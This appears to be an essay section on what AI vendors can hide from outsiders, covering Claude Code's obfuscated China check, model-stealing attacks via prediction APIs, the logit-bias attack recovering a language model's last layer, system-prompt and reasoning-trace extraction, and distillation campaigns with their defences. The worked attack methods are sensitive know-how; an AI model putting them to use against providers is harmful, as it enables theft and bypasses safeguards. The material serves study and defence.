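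Anthropic did obfuscate one part of the client. From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, Claude Code checked whether a user who connected through a proxy server seemed to be in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, it reported the result by changing the date format and the apostrophe in a sentence of the system prompt. To hide the strings it searched for, the client XORed each character with the number 91. This turns ".cn" into "u85", so a text search for Chinese web addresses finds nothing. Applying the same operation again restores the text.

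This is about the weakest string encryption possible, but it seems to have kept the check out of public view for some three months, even though thousands of people had just been studying the client. A Reddit user found the check by reverse engineering. An Anthropic employee said it was an experiment to deter unauthorised resellers and the copying of models, and that the team was removing it. By then, hiding the check had probably done more harm than the check had done good. Claude Code can read files and run commands on its users' computers, so users have good reason to object to parts they can't inspect.

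Anthropic has since made one of the permission checks depend more on its servers. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks many tool calls for the user. If the server couldn't check a call, the client used to fall back on a built-in classifier for users who had turned off telemetry or remote feature settings. Since November 2026, it has asked these users or refused the call instead (Anthropic, 2026). Users can restore the old behaviour with a setting, and the change doesn't apply to people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Outsiders normally have only black-box access to the check on the server.

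## What can be learned from a server by sending requests

A vendor that keeps its code on a server gives outsiders only black-box access, as long as nobody breaks in. This is roughly the protection that virtual black-box obfuscation is meant to provide. Outsiders can still learn about the code from the server's responses, and how much they learn depends on how much information those responses contain.

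Obfuscating the server's code would not reduce this. Suppose a procedure, A, works out some fact about a program P only by sending inputs and reading outputs. An obfuscated version, O(P), has to give the same outputs, so A gets the same answers and reaches the same conclusion:

A<sup>P</sup> = A<sup>O(P)</sup>

The superscript shows which program A queries. This learnability limit applies to every obfuscator, including future ones, without any cryptographic assumption. To hide something that the answers reveal, a vendor has to change the answers or restrict who can request them and how often, and either change also affects honest users.

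### The handler's three secrets

An attacker can find the limit L in the example handler with ten requests. L has 1,024 possible values, and each answer, accept or refuse, can rule out half of those that remain. If L is 700, the search goes like this:

| Length of request | Answer | Values of L still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 513 | accept | 513–1,024 |
| 769 | refuse | 513–768 |
| 641 | accept | 641–768 |
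| 705 | refuse | 641–704 |
| 673 | accept | 673–704 |
| 689 | accept | 689–704 |
| 697 | accept | 697–704 |
| 701 | refuse | 697–700 |
| 699 | accept | 699–700 |
| 700 | accept | 700 |

The vendor could obscure the limit by picking a new one at random between 650 and 750 characters for every request. An attacker who sent enough requests would still learn the range. Honest users would find that the server sometimes accepts a 700-character request and sometimes refuses it.

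Guessing the token K is infeasible because each wrong guess rules out only one of 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> values. But a server that stops comparing at the first wrong byte could reveal the token byte by byte through small differences in response time. A comparison that always takes the same time avoids this.

The hidden instructions are harder to classify because the model processes them together with the request, and its answer depends on both. A model can repeat, translate or summarise any text in its input. An instruction to keep that text confidential is only more text, and the model may not follow it. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that carefully written requests could get around every existing safeguard against the theft of system prompts.

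Even if a model never repeats its instructions, an attacker can infer some of them from its answers. One of the Apple prompts found in 2024 limited email replies to 50 words, and anyone who requested 20 replies and counted the words could have guessed the limit. This method can't recover wording that makes no difference to the answers, but a competitor who wants to copy the product needs the effect of the instructions more than their wording.

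### Exact and approximate learning

Let f be the function that the server computes and h the attacker's copy. Exact learning means that h(x) = f(x) for every input x. Approximate learning allows some errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a copy for which

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

when x comes from some distribution of requests. Here ε is the error rate and δ is the chance that the learner fails altogether.

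The token check resists only exact learning. If an attacker copies the handler without the operator branch, the copy is wrong only on requests that carry K. Ordinary users never send those requests, so the copy is almost perfect by the approximate standard, even though the attacker has not found K.

Keyed cryptographic functions resist both kinds of learning. Suppose the server also returned a 128-bit tag for each request, computed from the request by a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Even after an attacker had collected as many tags as was practical, the tag for a new request would still look random. A copy that predicted even 1% of new tags correctly would let the attacker tell the function from a random one, which cannot be done efficiently if the pseudorandom function is secure.

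Filters and language models are useful because they treat similar inputs in related ways, but this also lets an attacker generalise from a sample of their outputs.

### Solving for a model in 2016

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang et al., 2016) describes how researchers copied models that ran on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They had trained these models themselves on public data, as stand-ins for a customer's private ones. The attack was easy because the services returned a precise confidence score along with each label, such as "spam".

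The simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds a constant and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·x + β)</sup>)

The attacker can undo the last step, since ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query then gives one linear equation, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find all the weights and the constant. With two features, three queries are enough:

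| Input | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | β = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | the first weight is 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | the second weight is 3 |

Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most across the two-class data sets. The queries would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so an attacker can copy a model cheaply even if it was expensive to train.

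Tramèr and colleagues copied two Amazon models on the live service with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two BigML decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and the slowest attack took 35 minutes. For the trees, they used the confidence score to recognise which branch an input had reached, then varied one feature at a time to find where the branch changed. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy matched the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

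A server can make copying harder by returning only the label. Tramèr and colleagues could still build copies from labels alone that matched the original on over 99% of inputs, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries, a hundredfold increase would raise the cost of copying the neural network from about $6 to $560. This might deter someone who only wants to avoid paying for queries, but probably not a spammer who wants a private copy of a filter to practise on.

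### One layer of a language model in 2024

Modern language models are far too large for these methods. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues instead recovered just the last layer, almost exactly.

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer calculates these l scores by multiplying h internal numbers by a fixed matrix W. h is much smaller than l. In Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and l is 32,000. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns of W. An attacker who collects the lists for many random prompts will find that, after the first h, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find h by counting the independent lists, and can also use them to recover W, except for an unknown h ×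 h matrix that mixes its columns.

No commercial service returned the full list of scores, but OpenAI's API showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fifth that served as a reference, and then corrected for the bias they had added. They repeated this until they had the full list.

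| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Recovering the layer took fewer than 20 million queries for ada and would have taken up to 400 million for the GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed the sizes.

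The attack did little immediate harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to a second layer, and the last layer is not a useful product by itself. But the attack showed that a provider can leak exact internal numbers through two API features that each seem harmless. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, so the costs in the table predate those changes.

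### Copying a model through its answers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity, where a copy behaves like the original on all inputs, from accuracy, where it performs equally well on a given task. A competitor usually needs only accuracy, which it can get through distillation (training one model on another's answers). According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In 2026, American companies reported that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale.

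That February post covered three Chinese companies. Anthropic added more cases in a September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The figures for Alibaba below come from CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and the figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek alone come from Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*. OpenAI described a July campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and Tom's Hardware reported its size in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

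| Company reporting | Attributed to | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July, over 3,500 accounts |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges from May to July |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million exchanges in about two weeks |
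| OpenAI, September | A core group linked to Moonshot | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, over 4,000 users |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's campaign also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These accusations come from competitors and rest largely on account data that outsiders can't check. The NSA, CISA and FBI support them in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. But the agencies also say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, so at least part of their report must be wrong.

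Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Xataka adds that some experts doubt distillation alone can explain how fast the Chinese models have improved. The evidence that large-scale copying took place is therefore better than the evidence about how much it helped.

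Many of the campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, because it makes especially good training data. Providers usually show only a summary. In Codex, the full reasoning passes through the user's machine in encrypted form. OpenAI says that the July operators obtained readable reasoning by manipulating interactions with the models, not by breaking this encryption. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that hidden reasoning could be recovered through the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies responded.

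Encryption therefore kept the client from reading the reasoning directly, but the server's answers could still reveal it. When a server decrypts a secret and gives it to a model, the model's answers can expose the secret, as they can with the handler's hidden instructions.

### Rate limits and account checks

A limit on requests can stop people from guessing a short code, but it can't protect L, because a server that allowed fewer than ten requests would be useless to honest users.

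Limits on each account also do little against distillation, because the copiers spread their requests across many accounts. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Divided among 3,500 accounts, that is about 860 each, or one every 100 seconds, and a busy programmer's coding agent could send as many. The July campaign against OpenAI averaged about four requests per user over its two busiest days, too few to be caught by any limit that ordinary users would tolerate.

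Providers therefore try to control who can open an account. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups because copiers had often used them. Honest members of these groups now have to prove more about themselves. New accounts still replace banned ones, and one reseller network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

### Coarser answers

A provider can also reveal less in each answer. Removing the bias setting from an API would stop the attack on the last layer, but developers use that setting to control a model's output, for example to keep it to a required format. A milder rule lets users either set a bias or see log-probabilities, but not both in one request. Carlini and colleagues found that this makes the attack about ten times as expensive, which would raise the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to $20,000. Adding enough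 random noise to the scores also works, but it makes them less useful to everyone.

Hiding the reasoning removes one way for users to check how the model reached an answer, and it protects less than providers hoped. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that write a plausible version of the missing reasoning from the question, the answer and, if available, the summary. In mathematics, science and coding, student models learned more from these reconstructions than from the answers and summaries alone.

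OpenAI's own evidence on how much exact reasoning helps a copier is mixed. It trained two copies of a student model, one on exact reasoning and one on what users normally see. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first usually did better after initial training. After further training, the first did better only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the second did better with less. Exact reasoning is still valuable to a copier, but withholding it doesn't prevent distillation.

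OpenAI seems to have become much better at withholding its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes internal tests in which automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

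No outsider has confirmed these figures, and attackers may find methods that the tests did not include. Even at a low rate, a persistent copier would still succeed sometimes. If each of 16,000 requests had a 0.2% chance of success, about 32 would succeed, compared with 8,640 at the old rate.

### Looking for patterns in the queries

A single request made to distill a model can look ordinary. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Anthropic became suspicious only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It now looks for such repetition, shared payment methods and timing, and attempts to draw out reasoning.

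This has produced the most encouraging results so far. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. That range is wide, since a 90% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies collected in the February cases, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. The estimate covers only copying that Anthropic can measure.

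Some copying leaves no unusual pattern in a provider's traffic. According to CNA, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. Such requests contain questions from real users. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that companies have also bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. A provider can't detect these purchases from its traffic, because the buyer never sends it a request.

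Detection requires providers to monitor their customers closely, and some customers will lose access by mistake. Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation alone. A company can also lose its customers' trust if it monitors them secretly, as with the hidden check in Claude Code.

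The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make the data less valuable. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it, which is arguably worse than a ban because the customer can't appeal. The agencies report that copiers already test the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures.

### Hidden instructions that nobody can read

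*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* proposes a way to protect the hidden instructions. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, but it can also process lists that don't correspond to any token. The method searches for a sequence of such lists that makes the model behave as it would with the original instructions. If an attacker gets the model to repeat its instructions, the result should be meaningless.

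Honest users lose little if the replacement behaves like the original on every request, but the vendor can test only a sample of requests. The vendor has to repeat the search whenever it changes the instructions or the model. It also has to run the model itself, because the usual commercial APIs accept text, not lists of numbers.

The proposal also aims to stop anyone who steals the replacement from learning anything about the original. The learnability limit rules this out for anything that affects the answers. If the original instructions limit replies to 50 words, the replacement must too, and an attacker can still find the limit by counting the words in the replies. The method can at most protect the wording, so that a competitor has to write its own instructions to get the same effect.
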